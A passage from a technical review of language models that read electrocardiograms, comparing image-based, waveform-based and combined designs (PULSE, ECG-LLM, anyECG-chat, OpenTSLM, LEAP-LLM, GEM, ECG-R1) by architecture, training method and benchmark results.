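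PULSE's score of 91.7 on CODE-15% doesn't answer the objection, because it is an average over six conditions, and first-degree block is only one of them. Five perfect scores and one no better than a coin flip would also average 91.7. In the preprint, PULSE's reports were good on rhythm and weaker on the shape of the waves and the diagnosis. This could be because the shrinking preserves large features better than small ones, though the training data could also explain it.

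### Getting the detail back

The simplest reply is to use more pixels. PULSE's encoder accepts only images of 336 by 336 pixels, so the software cuts a larger picture into several squares of that size and encodes each one, along with a small version of the whole page. With two squares across the width of the page, each pixel covers 15 ms instead of 30. The computation required grows quickly, because doubling the width and height quadruples the number of patches. A 336-by-336 picture has 576 patches, and an 896-by-896 picture has 4,096.

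Cropping the page lead by lead uses the pixels more efficiently. In the standard layout, most leads occupy 62.5 mm of paper. If one of these leads fills an image 896 pixels wide, each pixel covers 2.8 ms, which is close to the 2 ms sampling interval of a 500 Hz waveform file. But the original photograph must contain that much detail. A sharp phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide has 1,000 pixels per lead, while a 1,000-pixel screenshot has only 250, and enlarging it adds no detail. Twelve crops would also take up 12 × 256 = 3,072 tokens in MedGemma. The model would still need the grid to judge the scale, and it would have to compare neighbouring leads across separate images.

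A more thorough solution is digitisation, which converts the picture back into a waveform. Software first straightens the page and measures the grid to find how many pixels make a millimetre. It separates the trace from the grid, identifies each lead, and records the height of the line at each point across the page, then converts these positions into milliseconds and millivolts. The software can do all of this on the full-size photograph, so the language model's image size no longer matters.

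Small tracing errors can still matter. ST elevation is the difference between two heights on the trace. If the software misplaces each height by one pixel in opposite directions, the error on an 896-pixel image is 0.056 mV, more than half the usual 0.1 mV threshold. On a 4,000-pixel photograph, the same two-pixel error is about 0.013 mV.

Researchers can measure the error by digitising a picture whose original waveform they have, as in the paired collection that Reyna and colleagues built. A common measure is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB),

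SNR = 10 log₁₀ (Σx² / Σ(x − y)²)

where x is the original voltage at each sample and y is the reconstructed one. A higher ratio means a smaller error, but it can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a lead has a typical (root-mean-square) voltage of 0.25 mV, and the software places the ST segment 0.1 mV too high for 100 ms of every 800 ms beat. The average squared signal is 0.0625 and the average squared error is 0.01 × 100/800 = 0.00125. The ratio is 50, or 17 dB. The error therefore has only a fiftieth of the signal's power, yet it could turn a normal ECG into an apparent heart attack. A digitisation program needs testing on the intervals and ST levels that doctors use, as well as on the overall match.

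PULSE reads pictures of ECGs without digitising them. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a calibrated tool that would measure intervals and voltages on paper ECGs and pass the numbers to the model. This would keep the main advantage of pictures, that anyone with a phone can supply one, but in suggesting it they concede that the model needs measurements it can't reliably make from the image. Where an ECG machine can export the waveform, nobody has to reconstruct it, and *ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) gives its language model the raw signal instead.

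## The case for giving the model the waveform

A waveform file contains measurements that a model can only estimate from a picture. At 500 samples a second, a PR interval of 190 ms covers 95 samples and one of 210 ms covers 105, a difference that almost disappears in a shrunken picture. The file also records all twelve leads for the full ten seconds, which the usual printout does not show.

The argument is stronger for long recordings. Some patients wear a heart monitor for days, and one hour of ECG at the standard paper speed is 90 metres long. A waveform encoder can process such a recording in pieces, so nobody has to fit it on a page. Some other signals have no standard image format. Doctors agreed long ago on how to print an ECG, but a developer who wants to send the output of a watch's movement sensor as an image has to invent a layout and train the model to read it.

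Developers can also have other software read the ECG and give the language model a written summary instead of the waveform. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) object in *UniPACT* that this discards "the very waveform patterns essential for expert-level prognosis". Their own model, which predicts outcomes for emergency patients, takes the raw signal.

### An encoder and a projector

Most waveform models copy the design of vision-language models and replace the image encoder with one for signals. ECG-LLM is an example. If x is the recording, f the encoder and g the projector, the language model receives

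z = g(f(x))

where z is a list of vectors that the software places in front of the user's question.

The number of vectors depends on how the encoder divides the signal. Selivanov and colleagues cut each lead into patches of 100 samples, which cover 200 ms. Each patch becomes one token, so a full recording of 60,000 numbers would take up 600 tokens, 50 for each lead, compared with 120,000 if someone typed the numbers into the prompt. ECG-LLM uses five seconds of each recording, which takes up 300 tokens.

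Training minimises the same next-token loss as PULSE's, with the signal's vectors z in place of the picture.

This training changes only the projector and a set of adapters, small matrices that adjust the language model. The encoder and the original weights of the language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, stay frozen. An adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of the width used in ECG-LLM contains about 1 million. The language model therefore keeps most of its general abilities.

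The team trained the projector alone for the first 1,500 steps, then trained it together with the adapters. An untrained projector produces vectors that the language model cannot use, and adapters trained on such vectors might learn to ignore the ECG and answer from what is common in medical text.

Tang and colleagues attached an ECG encoder to MedGemma in much the same way, which shows that other developers can add the parts that Google's release lacks.

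This design also extends to longer recordings. *anyECG-chat* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces every signal to 100 samples a second and splits each lead into two-second patches. A ten-second 12-lead ECG gives 12 × 5 = 60 patches, and a vector summarising the whole recording brings the total to 61 tokens. The software cuts longer recordings into ten-second pieces and joins the results, so 40 seconds takes 241 tokens. It fills any missing lead with zeros.

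The researchers tested whether anyECG-chat could identify when an abnormality occurs. They scored each answer by dividing the time covered by both the model's answer and the correct one by the time covered by either. On ten-second, two-lead recordings from a European collection, anyECG-chat scored 70.9%, compared with 49.6% for a program built to segment ECGs. It scored 58.3% on recordings of up to a minute, which the segmentation program could not handle. On a collection of abnormal rhythms, however, anyECG-chat did somewhat worse than the segmentation program, even on short recordings. PULSE scored zero because it named leads when asked for times. But MEIT, another model that takes waveforms, also scored zero, so the waveform was not enough without training examples that give the time of each abnormality.

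### How the encoder learns

An encoder with random weights produces useless vectors, so developers usually train it on ECGs before they connect it to a language model. There are two main training methods.

The first, masking, needs only the signals. Selivanov and colleagues split five seconds of ECG into 300 patches, hide 75% of them, and train the encoder and a temporary decoder to reconstruct the hidden patches from the other 75. The loss is

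L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where M is the set of hidden patches, xᵢ is an original patch and x̂ᵢ is its reconstruction. To do well, the encoder has to learn how ECGs behave, such as how beats repeat and how the leads relate to each other. Lead II, for instance, is the sum of leads I and III. The team then discards the decoder and keeps the encoder.

Masking can use any stored ECG, with or without a report. But squared error puts most weight on large features. A 1 mV error in the height of a QRS complex counts a hundred times as much per sample as a 0.1 mV error in the ST segment, though the smaller error may matter more to the patient.

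The second method trains the encoder to match ECGs with their written reports. A second encoder turns each report into a vector, and training brings each ECG's vector closer to that of its own report than to those of other patients' reports. In its usual form, the loss for ECG i is

Lᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

where sᵢⱼ measures how similar ECG i is to report j. Suppose an ECG scores 2 with its own report and 0 with two others. The fraction is e² / (e² + 2) = 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If all three scores were equal, the loss would be 1.10.

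Matching trains the encoder to pick out what doctors write about, but does little to make it keep anything else. It also treats two patients with identical "normal ECG" reports as a mismatch. Li and colleagues used this method on about 800,000 ECGs and their reports. Starting from random weights instead lowered average classification performance from 71.1 to 68.2 and the score for locating abnormalities from 56.1 to 53.7. The drops are modest, probably because the later training also used hundreds of thousands of reports.

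### Cross-attention

A projector turns every patch of signal into a token, and each token in a language model's sequence can interact with the others, so the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the sequence's length. Google's Med-Gemini-S avoided this by using cross-attention. *OpenTSLM* (2025) compares both designs in a family of open models for medical text and time series.

One variant, OpenTSLM-SoftPrompt, places the signal's vectors between pieces of text, much as ECG-LLM does. The other, OpenTSLM-Flamingo, first compresses each signal into a fixed number of vectors, however long the recording. Extra layers inside the language model then compute

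x + γ · softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where x holds the text vectors, Q is computed from the text, K and V are computed from the signal, and d is the length of each vector in Q and K. For each text token, QKᵀ gives a score for how relevant each signal vector is. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the weights produce an average of the vectors in V. The layer adds this average to the text vector, scaled by a learned number γ. If γ is zero, the signal has no effect.

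Suppose a question has 100 tokens and a 12-lead ECG has 50 patches per lead every ten seconds. With the signal in the token sequence, a ten-second recording produces 700 tokens and 700² = 490,000 pairs, and a one-minute recording produces 3,700 tokens and 13.7 million pairs. If cross-attention instead compresses each lead into 64 vectors, the text tokens form 100² pairs with each other and 100 × 768 with the signal, a total of 86,800 whether the recording lasts ten seconds or an hour. The compression step must process the whole recording, so total computation still grows with its length, but much more slowly. In the experiments, the cross-attention variant's memory use also scaled better as the signals became longer and more numerous.

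But as the recording gets longer, the same number of vectors has to represent more signal. In an hour of ECG, one abnormal beat among more than 4,000 could easily be lost in the compression. Compression is therefore most useful for questions about the whole recording, such as whether the rhythm is regular.

The researchers also tested OpenTSLM on classifying 30-second brain recordings (EEG) as wakefulness, dreaming sleep or one of three depths of other sleep. The best result with an encoder trained from scratch was 69.88%. Language models trained on the same signals written out as text reached only 9.05% and evidently failed to learn the task. Models trained on text did much better at recognising activities such as walking and cycling from a movement sensor, scoring 60.44% compared with 65.44% for OpenTSLM. A likely reason is length, since each movement sample contains 384 numbers, while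 30 seconds of this EEG contain about 3,000.

The researchers also tried encoders already trained to forecast many kinds of time series. These scored slightly lower on sleep (68.33%) and slightly higher on movement (67.64%). So far, then, medical signals have no equivalent of the ready-made image encoders that PULSE and MedGemma were built on.

### Turning the signal into symbols

Some developers convert the signal into symbols and add these to the language model's vocabulary, as if they were words of a new language. Han, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ECG-Byte*, do this without a neural encoder. They first rescale each voltage X to a number between 0 and 1:

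X′ = (X − p₁ + 0.5) / (p₉₉ − p₁ + 1)

where p₁ and p₉₉ are the voltages that 1% and 99% of all training samples fall below. They then multiply X′ by 26, round down, and use the result to choose a letter from a to z. Suppose p₁ is −0.5 mV and p₉₉ is 1 mV. A flat ST segment at 0 mV gives 26 × 0.4 = 10.4, which is the letter k. An ST segment raised by 0.1 mV gives 11.4, which is l. With these values, the threshold for a heart attack is about one letter wide.

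The software then shortens the string by repeatedly replacing the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. For example, replacing kk with A turns kkkkllkkkk into AAllAA, and replacing AA with B turns that into BllB. This reduces ten symbols to four without losing any further detail. Language models use the same algorithm to split ordinary text into tokens.

The team reports competitive results with training that was three times as fast as with a separately trained encoder and used 48% of the data. Researchers can also trace each token back to a known stretch of the ECG. However, the software writes out the leads one after another, so two measurements from the same instant in neighbouring leads start 500 letters apart. To compare neighbouring leads for ST elevation, a model must learn to line them up.

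Yang, Sun and Shi (2025), in *HeartLLM*, use an encoder first and turn its output into symbols. At each time step, the encoder's vector shrinks to four numbers between 0 and 1, and the software rounds each to one of six levels. This gives 6⁴ = 1,296 possible symbols. If the levels are v₁ to v₄, each from 0 to 5, the symbol's number is

v₁ + 6v₂ + 36v₃ + 216v₄

so levels 2, 0, 5 and 1 give symbol 2 + 0 + 180 + 216 = 398. A decoder learns to rebuild the waveform from the rounded values, which pushes the encoder to preserve what matters for its shape.

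The researchers then train the language model to predict the next ECG symbol from earlier ones, just as it learned to predict the next word. This stage needs no reports, and Yang and colleagues present that as a major advantage because pairing ECGs with text is expensive. However, the last stage of training still uses written reports and answers. In their tests, removing the rounding step made results worse on every task. They suggest that rounding suppresses noise, though it could also suppress a small abnormality.

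### Rewriting the signal as text

ECG-aBcDe goes further and uses ordinary letters, so that any language model can learn the notation without new parts or a new vocabulary. Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ECG-aBcDe*, reduce the trace to its main turning points. Their software looks for a simplified trace x that minimises

½ Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ Σ |xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁|

where y is the original signal. The first term keeps x close to y. The second is zero wherever x is straight, so the result consists of straight segments with a limited number of bends, and a larger λ leaves fewer bends. A lower-case letter then gives the voltage at each bend, and a capital gives the time until the next. The string "aBc" means a low voltage, a short gap and a slightly higher voltage.

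The capitals are there because language models count badly. In a notation with one letter per sample, such as ECG-Byte's before merging, a model has to count letters to measure the time between beats. Xia and colleagues tested this by giving a small Llama model strings of 500 letters, all Z except for three Qs, and asking for the number of Zs in the shorter of the two gaps between Qs. After 200,000 training examples, the model was right only 65% of the time when the answer was between 126 and 150. At 250 samples a second, gaps of that length match a heart rate of 100 to 120 beats a minute.

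This test is harsher than clinical practice because it counts an answer that is off by one, an error of only 4 ms, as wrong. The model also had just 1 billion parameters, and a larger one could write code to count. But the result helps explain why more training data may not teach a model to measure intervals.

The notation loses some of the waveform's exact timing, even though it was designed to make timing explicit. Each capital letter covers a range of gap lengths, and the rounding errors add up along the trace. When the team converted the letters back into a waveform, the beats had drifted to the right, and the peaks had to be realigned before the team could compare it with the original.

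ECG-aBcDe scored about 43 on BLEU-4, while the best earlier method scored 15. BLEU-4 measures how many four-word sequences an answer shares with the reference. The two methods scored almost the same on METEOR, another measure of similarity to the reference text. Neither metric measures whether the diagnosis is right. Li and colleagues point out that a report of sinus tachycardia (a fast rhythm) can earn credit for similarity when the correct answer is sinus bradycardia (a slow one).

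Adding signal data to an existing assistant's prompt seems to achieve little. Anil (2025) tested MedGemma and two other medical vision-language models in a master's thesis at Missouri University of Science and Technology, *Performance of Standard Medical MLLMs on ECG Image Data*. In preliminary results, adding the ECG time series to a prompt that already contained text and a plot did not improve diagnosis. Anil attributes this to the models' training, which centred on images. This fits the other evidence, since every successful method above involves training the language model on the new input.

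### How much of the recording gets through

The argument for waveforms depends on the model receiving the exact signal, but most of these systems discard part of it before it reaches the language model. The table compares four of the systems with a printout. A lead-second is one second of one lead, so a full ECG has 120.

| Input | Finest time step | Lead-seconds used | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
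| ECG-LLM | 2 ms | 60 | Kept in millivolts |
| ECG-Byte | 4 ms | 24 | 26 levels |
| HeartLLM | 2 ms | 120 | Each lead rescaled |
| anyECG-chat | 10 ms | 120 | Each lead rescaled |
| Usual printout, 896 pixels wide | 11 ms | 37.5 | 0.028 mV per pixel |

ECG-Byte processes two seconds at a time, so it receives less of the recording than someone with the printout does. Although anyECG-chat receives every lead in full, its time steps are barely finer than the pixels of an image at MedGemma's input size.

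Rescaling causes a more serious loss. Li and colleagues rescale each lead to run from −1 to 1 to reduce the effect of differences between machines. But a lead with a 1 mV spike and an ST segment raised by 0.1 mV then looks identical to one with a 2 mV spike and an ST segment raised by 0.2 mV. The STEMI criteria depend on absolute voltage, so nobody could apply them to the result. *OpenTSLM* describes a simple remedy, which is to state the rescaled signal's original mean and spread in the text of the prompt. The model then has to combine these values with the signal.

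### What waveforms have gained on tests

UniPACT gives some of the best evidence that the ECG signal adds information. Tang and colleagues combined the ECG with basic records (such as age, weight, blood pressure and temperature) written out as sentences. The model answered yes-or-no questions about 1,443 outcomes in emergency patients, from specific diagnoses to death. The table gives the AUC multiplied by 100.

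| Input | Diagnosis | Deterioration | Intensive care | Death | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG only | 66.05 | 74.80 | 71.89 | 79.79 | 73.13 |
| Records only | 69.97 | 87.36 | 82.62 | 83.37 | 80.83 |
| Both | 83.98 | 91.17 | 90.50 | 91.82 | 89.37 |

The earlier specialist model for this test, which has no language model, averaged 88.90. UniPACT leads it by only half a point but, unlike the specialist model, can answer questions in words. The average also gives the two questions about intensive care as much weight as all 1,428 diagnoses together. UniPACT's benefit is clearer in the diagnoses, where it was reliably above 80 on 868, compared with 609 for the specialist model.

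Tang and colleagues also removed inputs from the full model. Without the vital signs, its mean score fell to 77.07. Without the ECG, it fell to 53.42, barely better than guessing and far below the 80.83 of a model trained on records alone. A hospital that used the full model on a patient with no ECG would still get yes-or-no predictions, but they would be nearly worthless. The study shows that the ECG helps, but not that the waveform is the best way to supply it, because it did not test a version that read the same ECGs as pictures.

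Selivanov and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving ECG-LLM the waveforms and PULSE plotted images of the same recordings. Another language model graded both models' reports. ECG-LLM did clearly better on recordings from UK Biobank, a large British health study, but it had trained on other UK Biobank patients and PULSE had not. On the MIMIC collection, from a hospital in Boston, the two were about equal, and PULSE's reports were slightly more complete.

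The results on intervals are disappointing if the reason for using the waveform is its exact timing. ECG-LLM did well on heart rate and QRS duration but worse on the PR interval. When asked whether a PTB-XL recording showed first-degree block, it was right 67% of the time. Always giving the most common answer scores about 68% across all the yes-or-no questions in that collection. On MIMIC it did better, at 83%. The team lists exact interval reasoning among the model's remaining weaknesses. One reason may be that they turned measurements into words such as "prolonged" before creating the training answers, so the model had little training in giving values in milliseconds.

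ECG-LLM can also answer questions about the structure of the heart, which doctors normally assess by ultrasound. It identified 86% of patients with at least moderate narrowing of the aortic valve, and 55% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.67, compared with 0.21 for a simple classifier using the same frozen encoder. The choice of threshold may explain part of the gap, but such a large gain from the same signal vectors needs confirmation by another team.

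The strongest comparison with pictures comes from *LEAP-LLM* (Agarwal, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model designed to keep track of which lead and which moment each piece of signal came from. The encoder processes each lead separately and produces 99 overlapping patches per lead, or 1,188 vectors in total. It labels each vector with its lead, time and group of leads. One branch then summarises each lead over time, giving 12 vectors, and a second summarises all the leads at each moment, giving 99. The language model receives these 111 vectors as tokens, while PULSE needs 2,879 tokens for a picture.

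The user's question guides both summaries. When the researchers asked about a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart, 79.8% of the model's attention went to leads II, III and aVF, which cover that wall. When they asked about the front wall using the same ECG, those leads received 9.1%. This focus saves tokens, but it could be risky if a doctor asks about the wrong wall, because the summaries may contain little about the damaged one.

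LEAP-LLM was trained mostly on ECGInstruct, the same questions and answers used to train PULSE, and one version uses the same language model, Vicuna, so the comparison is unusually fair. Agarwal and colleagues compared LEAP-LLM with PULSE's original scores, but the table uses the higher scores of the revised PULSE. The last column shows a version of LEAP-LLM without the lead-and-time structure, the guidance from the question or the labels.

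| Test | PULSE (revised) | LEAP-LLM with Vicuna | LEAP-LLM with Qwen3 | Waveform without the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, AUC | 82.9 | 83.6 | 83.5 | Not reported |
| CODE-15%, AUC | 91.7 | 92.2 | 91.7 | Not reported |
| CSN, accuracy | 87.9 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| G12EC, accuracy | 81.4 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 71.2 |

The full model is hardly better than PULSE on the first two collections, which both models trained on, but it leads by about three to six points on the other two, which were new to both. The plain waveform version scored about ten points below PULSE, so a developer who simply replaces the picture with the waveform could end up with a worse model. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, an untrained waveform encoder performed worse than a trained image encoder. The waveform seems to help only with a well-trained encoder and a good way of organising its output.

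Agarwal and colleagues also replaced the vectors of selected leads with average ones. In patients with a heart attack in the lower wall, replacing the leads that cover that wall cut the probability of the correct answer by 50.5%, compared with 6.8% for the front leads. The model evidently uses the relevant leads for this diagnosis. GEM and ECG-R1, two models that take both the picture and the waveform, came closest to LEAP-LLM's scores.

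### Scarce data, machine-written explanations and unfamiliar devices

Waveform models need signals paired with text, and few hospitals share both. MIMIC supplied 83% of the ECGs used to train ECG-LLM, the reports for anyECG-chat, the data for HeartLLM's symbol training and the patients for UniPACT. Much of the progress therefore depends on the machines, patients and reporting habits of the one hospital that produced MIMIC. Picture models such as PULSE have the same weakness, because developers plot their training images from the same files, but they can at least start with a trained image encoder.

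Developers use language models to write missing text. For ECG-LLM, a language model wrote more than 4 million questions and answers from measurements and diagnoses, without access to the waveform. About 297,000 of these included step-by-step reasoning. The model's instructions were also to present findings from heart scans as if they could be inferred from the ECG, and not to mention the scan. ECG-LLM may therefore report an enlarged chamber in the same tone as the heart rate, although the enlargement is a statistical guess and the heart rate is a measurement.

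The explanations used to train OpenTSLM have a different problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o a plot of each signal and the correct answer, and had it write reasoning that led to that answer, so it could always reach the right conclusion even if it misread the plot. A model trained on such explanations learns to sound as if it reasons from the signal, which is a different skill from actually reasoning from it. The training data was also created partly by having a general model read pictures of signals, the method that waveform models are supposed to improve on.

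Files from other devices can cause errors that nobody notices. If an encoder built for 500 samples a second receives a file with 250, ten seconds of signal look like five, and a heart rate of 70 looks like 140. Misjudging the paper speed of a printout causes the same kind of error. Software can prevent it by reading the sampling rate from the file and converting the signal, as Selivanov and colleagues did for one of their collections, but the conversion cannot restore detail that the device never recorded. The order of the leads also varies. MIMIC stores aVR where PTB-XL stores aVL, and a model that confused them would interpret one view of the heart as another.

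Even with these details corrected, some models do badly on collections they weren't trained on. HeartLLM averaged 55.0% on questions about PTB-XL when it had trained on that collection, and 40.7% when it had trained only on MIMIC. On the yes-or-no questions, the MIMIC-only version scored 68.9%, about one point more than always giving the most common answer. When Agarwal and colleagues tested HeartLLM on CSN and G12EC, it scored 13.3% and 11.4%, about the same as guessing, though the eight-option format may have contributed. LEAP-LLM's results on the same two collections show that a waveform model can work on recordings from unfamiliar hospitals, at least when all twelve leads are present.

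Home devices often record only one or two leads. Li and colleagues imitated this by setting one lead of a two-lead recording to zero. On the European collection, hiding the first lead reduced anyECG-chat's score for locating abnormalities only from 70.9% to 66.4%, but hiding the second reduced it to 34.7%. The researchers say the abnormality probably appeared only in the hidden lead. If so, a better encoder would not have found it either.

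## Models that take the waveform and the picture together

A patient may have a waveform file from one hospital and a paper printout from another, and a model built for one form can't use the other. Several teams have therefore built models that accept both. Lan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the first of these in *GEM*. They argue that ECG reading already combines the two forms, because software measures the raw signal and suggests a diagnosis, which a doctor then checks against the twelve-lead trace. They also expect that a waveform encoder may miss patterns spread across the page, while an image encoder may miss fine timing.

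In their experiments, the team plotted every picture from the same waveform that the model received, so the picture contains no extra information about the heart. If the picture helps, it must be because the image encoder extracts something that the waveform encoder misses.

### GEM's shared projector

GEM's waveform encoder, ECG-CoCa, learned by matching ECGs with their reports. Its image encoder is CLIP, which PULSE also uses. The two encoders produce vectors of different lengths, so a small network A first converts the signal vectors to the length of the image vectors. A single projector P then turns both kinds into tokens:

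z_signal = P(A(e_signal))

z_image = P(e_image)

where e is an encoder's output and z is what the language model receives. The signal tokens come first, then the image tokens, then the user's question.

Lan and colleagues call this alignment, but the training loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token of the answer. It has no term that compares the signal vectors with the image vectors of the same ECG, so the two sets of vectors become similar only as far as that helps the model answer. The team froze both encoders and trained A, P and the language model together in a single pass through the data.

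### Training answers written from measurements

Most of GEM's training data is ECGInstruct, the collection used to train PULSE. Lan and colleagues added 30,000 question-answer pairs, called ECG-Grounding. Software measured 14 features of each lead, most of them beat by beat, including the PR interval, the QRS duration and the shape of the ST segment. GPT-4o then wrote an interpretation from these measurements, following instructions on how a cardiologist works through an ECG.

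Lan (2025), in a conference presentation of *GEM*, gives an example with intervals of 390, 255 and 517 ms between successive beats. GPT-4o's answer cites the short interval and the long one after it as evidence of a premature beat. This makes sense, because the beat after a premature one often arrives at its usual time, so the intervals before and after the early beat add up to about twice the normal interval. Here they add up to 772 ms, close to twice the first interval (780 ms).

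Answers like this have a better basis than those in ECGInstruct, which Llama 3 wrote from reports alone, but they can still be wrong. In one case, GPT-4o found no evidence of a heart attack or poor blood supply to the heart muscle, but a cardiologist suspected poor supply based on the chest leads.

### What GEM gained

In their published abstract, Lan and colleagues report gains of 7.4% on the CSN collection, 22.7% in explainability and 25.3% in grounding, which means tying a statement to the lead, beat or measurement that supports it. The CSN gain is the difference in percentage points between GEM and the original version of PULSE. The table also includes PULSE's revised scores and GEM's scores when trained from either LLaVA, a general vision-language model, or PULSE itself.

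| Test | PULSE (original) | PULSE (revised) | GEM from LLaVA | GEM from PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, AUC | 82.4 | 82.9 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| CODE-15%, AUC | 90.7 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| CPSC 2018, AUC | 76.9 | 80.7 | 74.1 | 79.1 |
| CSN, accuracy | 85.2 | 87.9 | 92.6 | 86.2 |
| G12EC, accuracy | 78.2 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 80.5 |

Against the revised PULSE, GEM's gain on CSN shrinks to 4.7 points, and the version that achieves it does worse on the first three tests. Neither version consistently beats the revised PULSE.

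Lan and colleagues also compared a version trained only on waveforms with one trained on both waveforms and pictures. Adding the picture raised the AUC from 81.2 to 82.7 on PTB-XL and from 90.8 to 91.3 on CODE-15%. But it lowered the score on all three collections new to the model, by 1.9 points on CPSC 2018, 1.5 on CSN and 0.3 on G12EC. The researchers conclude that using both forms plays a critical role, but these results support that only weakly.

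GEM's advantage is clearer in its explanations. On 2,381 ECGs from the MIMIC collection, GPT-4o graded the diagnosis accuracy of GEM's reports at 86%, compared with 76% for PULSE. For grounding, it gave GEM about 75 out of 100, compared with 50 for PULSE. However, GPT-4o also wrote GEM's extra training answers, so it may have given higher scores to reports in that style. Lan acknowledges that using a language model as the judge may introduce bias.

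*ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded the same test with another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1. GEM's diagnosis accuracy was 74.7% and PULSE's was 66.1%, so GEM kept most of its lead, but both scores fell by about ten points. Accuracy here is the share of diagnostic claims that earn at least partial credit, so it depends on how the grader counts claims. For one ECG, GPT-4o credited the model with identifying a slow rhythm and a heart attack in the lower wall. DeepSeek listed six claims in the model's report, credited four, and rejected two that had no support in the reference, including disease of the left main coronary artery. An accuracy of 75% therefore doesn't mean that three in four patients got a correct diagnosis.

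### ECG-R1's separate projectors

Jin and colleagues have two objections to GEM's design. GEM inserts the signal tokens at the place in the prompt reserved for an image, which assumes that every waveform comes with a picture. It also uses one projector, P, for two very different kinds of vector, so P's weights are a compromise between them.

ECG-R1 gives each form its own projector:

z_signal = P_S(e_signal)

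z_image = P_I(e_image)

where P_S and P_I share no weights. The prompt also has separate places for the two forms. An explicit ecg tag marks where the signal tokens go, and the waveform encoder runs only if the tag is present. A user with only a photograph leaves the tag out. The waveform encoder is the same as GEM's, but the image encoder and the language model come from Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model with 8 billion parameters.

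Jin and colleagues also replaced ECG-Grounding because they found medical errors in it, such as confusing low voltage in the limb leads with the voltage criteria for a thickened ventricle. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 write 30,000 new interpretations by following a step-by-step protocol with numerical thresholds from an ECG textbook.

One experiment suggests that the new text mattered more than the new projectors when models received both the waveform and the picture. ECG-R1's design scored 74.3% on diagnosis accuracy when trained with ECG-Grounding, about the same as GEM's 74.7%. It scored 79.3% when trained with the protocol-based text for the same ECGs. DeepSeek both wrote that text and graded the answers, but a third language model, GLM-5, also graded the finished ECG-R1 above GEM, by 83.3% to 79.0%.

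Four cardiologists rated reports on 100 of the test ECGs. For freedom from medical errors, they gave ECG-R1 an average of 4.34 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for PULSE and 3.89 for GEM. PULSE scored slightly higher than GEM, probably because its shorter reports leave less room for mistakes.

### Random removal during training

Separate projectors let a user supply only the waveform or only the picture, but a model that has always received both may do badly with just one. Jin and colleagues therefore removed the picture from a random quarter of the training examples and the waveform from another quarter, leaving both in the rest. In a tenth of the examples with both, they also swapped the order of the signal and image tokens.

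They prove a bound on how badly the model can do in the worst of these four arrangements:

R_worst ≤ R_average / α

where R is the expected loss and α is the probability of the rarest arrangement. The proof is short. The average includes each arrangement's loss multiplied by its probability, and no loss is negative, so none can exceed the average divided by its probability. The swapped order occurs in 5% of examples, so its loss could be 20 times the average. With only a picture, which occurs in 25%, the loss could be four times the average. A guarantee this loose allows a large drop in accuracy, so the case for random removal depends on the experiments.

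A second result limits how much the model's readings of the waveform and the picture can differ, provided that the two contain nearly the same information. Jin and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the picture is made from the waveform. It is reasonable for heart rate, but not for a single abnormal beat that the printed layout leaves out. A model that gives the same reading for both has then either missed the beat in the waveform or reported a beat that the picture doesn't show.

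### Rewarding stated evidence

After this training, the team used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer's score is

R = R_format + R_diagnosis + R_evidence

The format reward is 1 if the answer contains written reasoning and 0 otherwise. The diagnosis reward is the number of diagnoses that appear in both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference lists atrial fibrillation and an old heart attack, and the model lists atrial fibrillation and a thickened ventricle, the reward is 1/3.

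For the evidence reward, DeepSeek chose at most three key phrases for each of the six steps in the reference reasoning. The reward is the share of phrases that appear in the matching step of the model's answer, averaged over the steps. If the phrase is "prolonged PR interval", a model that writes "the PR interval is long" may get no credit. The answer is compared only with the reference phrases, not with the ECG trace, so a model that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that measures the interval.

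Adding the evidence reward to reinforcement learning raised diagnosis accuracy only slightly, from 79.96% to 80.29%. It raised the score for relevant and correct evidence from individual leads more, from 4.72 to 5.81. It also stopped the answers from getting shorter during training, as they had when only the format and the diagnosis were rewarded. These scores don't measure whether a model reached its diagnosis from the evidence it states. Oh and colleagues separately tested the step-by-step reasoning of both GEM and ECG-R1.

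### What happens when one form is missing

Jin and colleagues then tested both models with one form removed. The table shows diagnosis accuracy with both forms and with the waveform alone. GEM's waveform-only figure is calculated from the 28.0% relative drop they report. The last three columns show how similar each model's waveform-only report is to its picture-only report on the same ECG, where 1 means identical. BLEU-4 measures shared sequences of one to four words and penalises overly short reports. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both reports in the same order, and the last column compares vectors that represent the reports' meaning.

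| Model | Both forms | Waveform only | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 74.7% | About 54% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| ECG-R1 without random removal | 82.0% | 36.8% | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| ECG-R1 | 80.3% | 77.9% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Random removal lowered ECG-R1's score by 1.7 points when both forms were present but raised it by 41 points when the picture was missing. With either form alone, ECG-R1 still scored higher than GEM did with both. Separate projectors did not prevent the collapse, since the version without random removal also had them and its score fell even further than GEM's.

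The waveform contains everything in the plotted picture, so these drops probably occurred because the models learned to rely on the picture. Their language models could already interpret image tokens but had never processed signal tokens, and when a model always receives both inputs, training does little to make it learn the harder one. UniPACT, the model for emergency patients, had a similar weakness when its ECG was removed.

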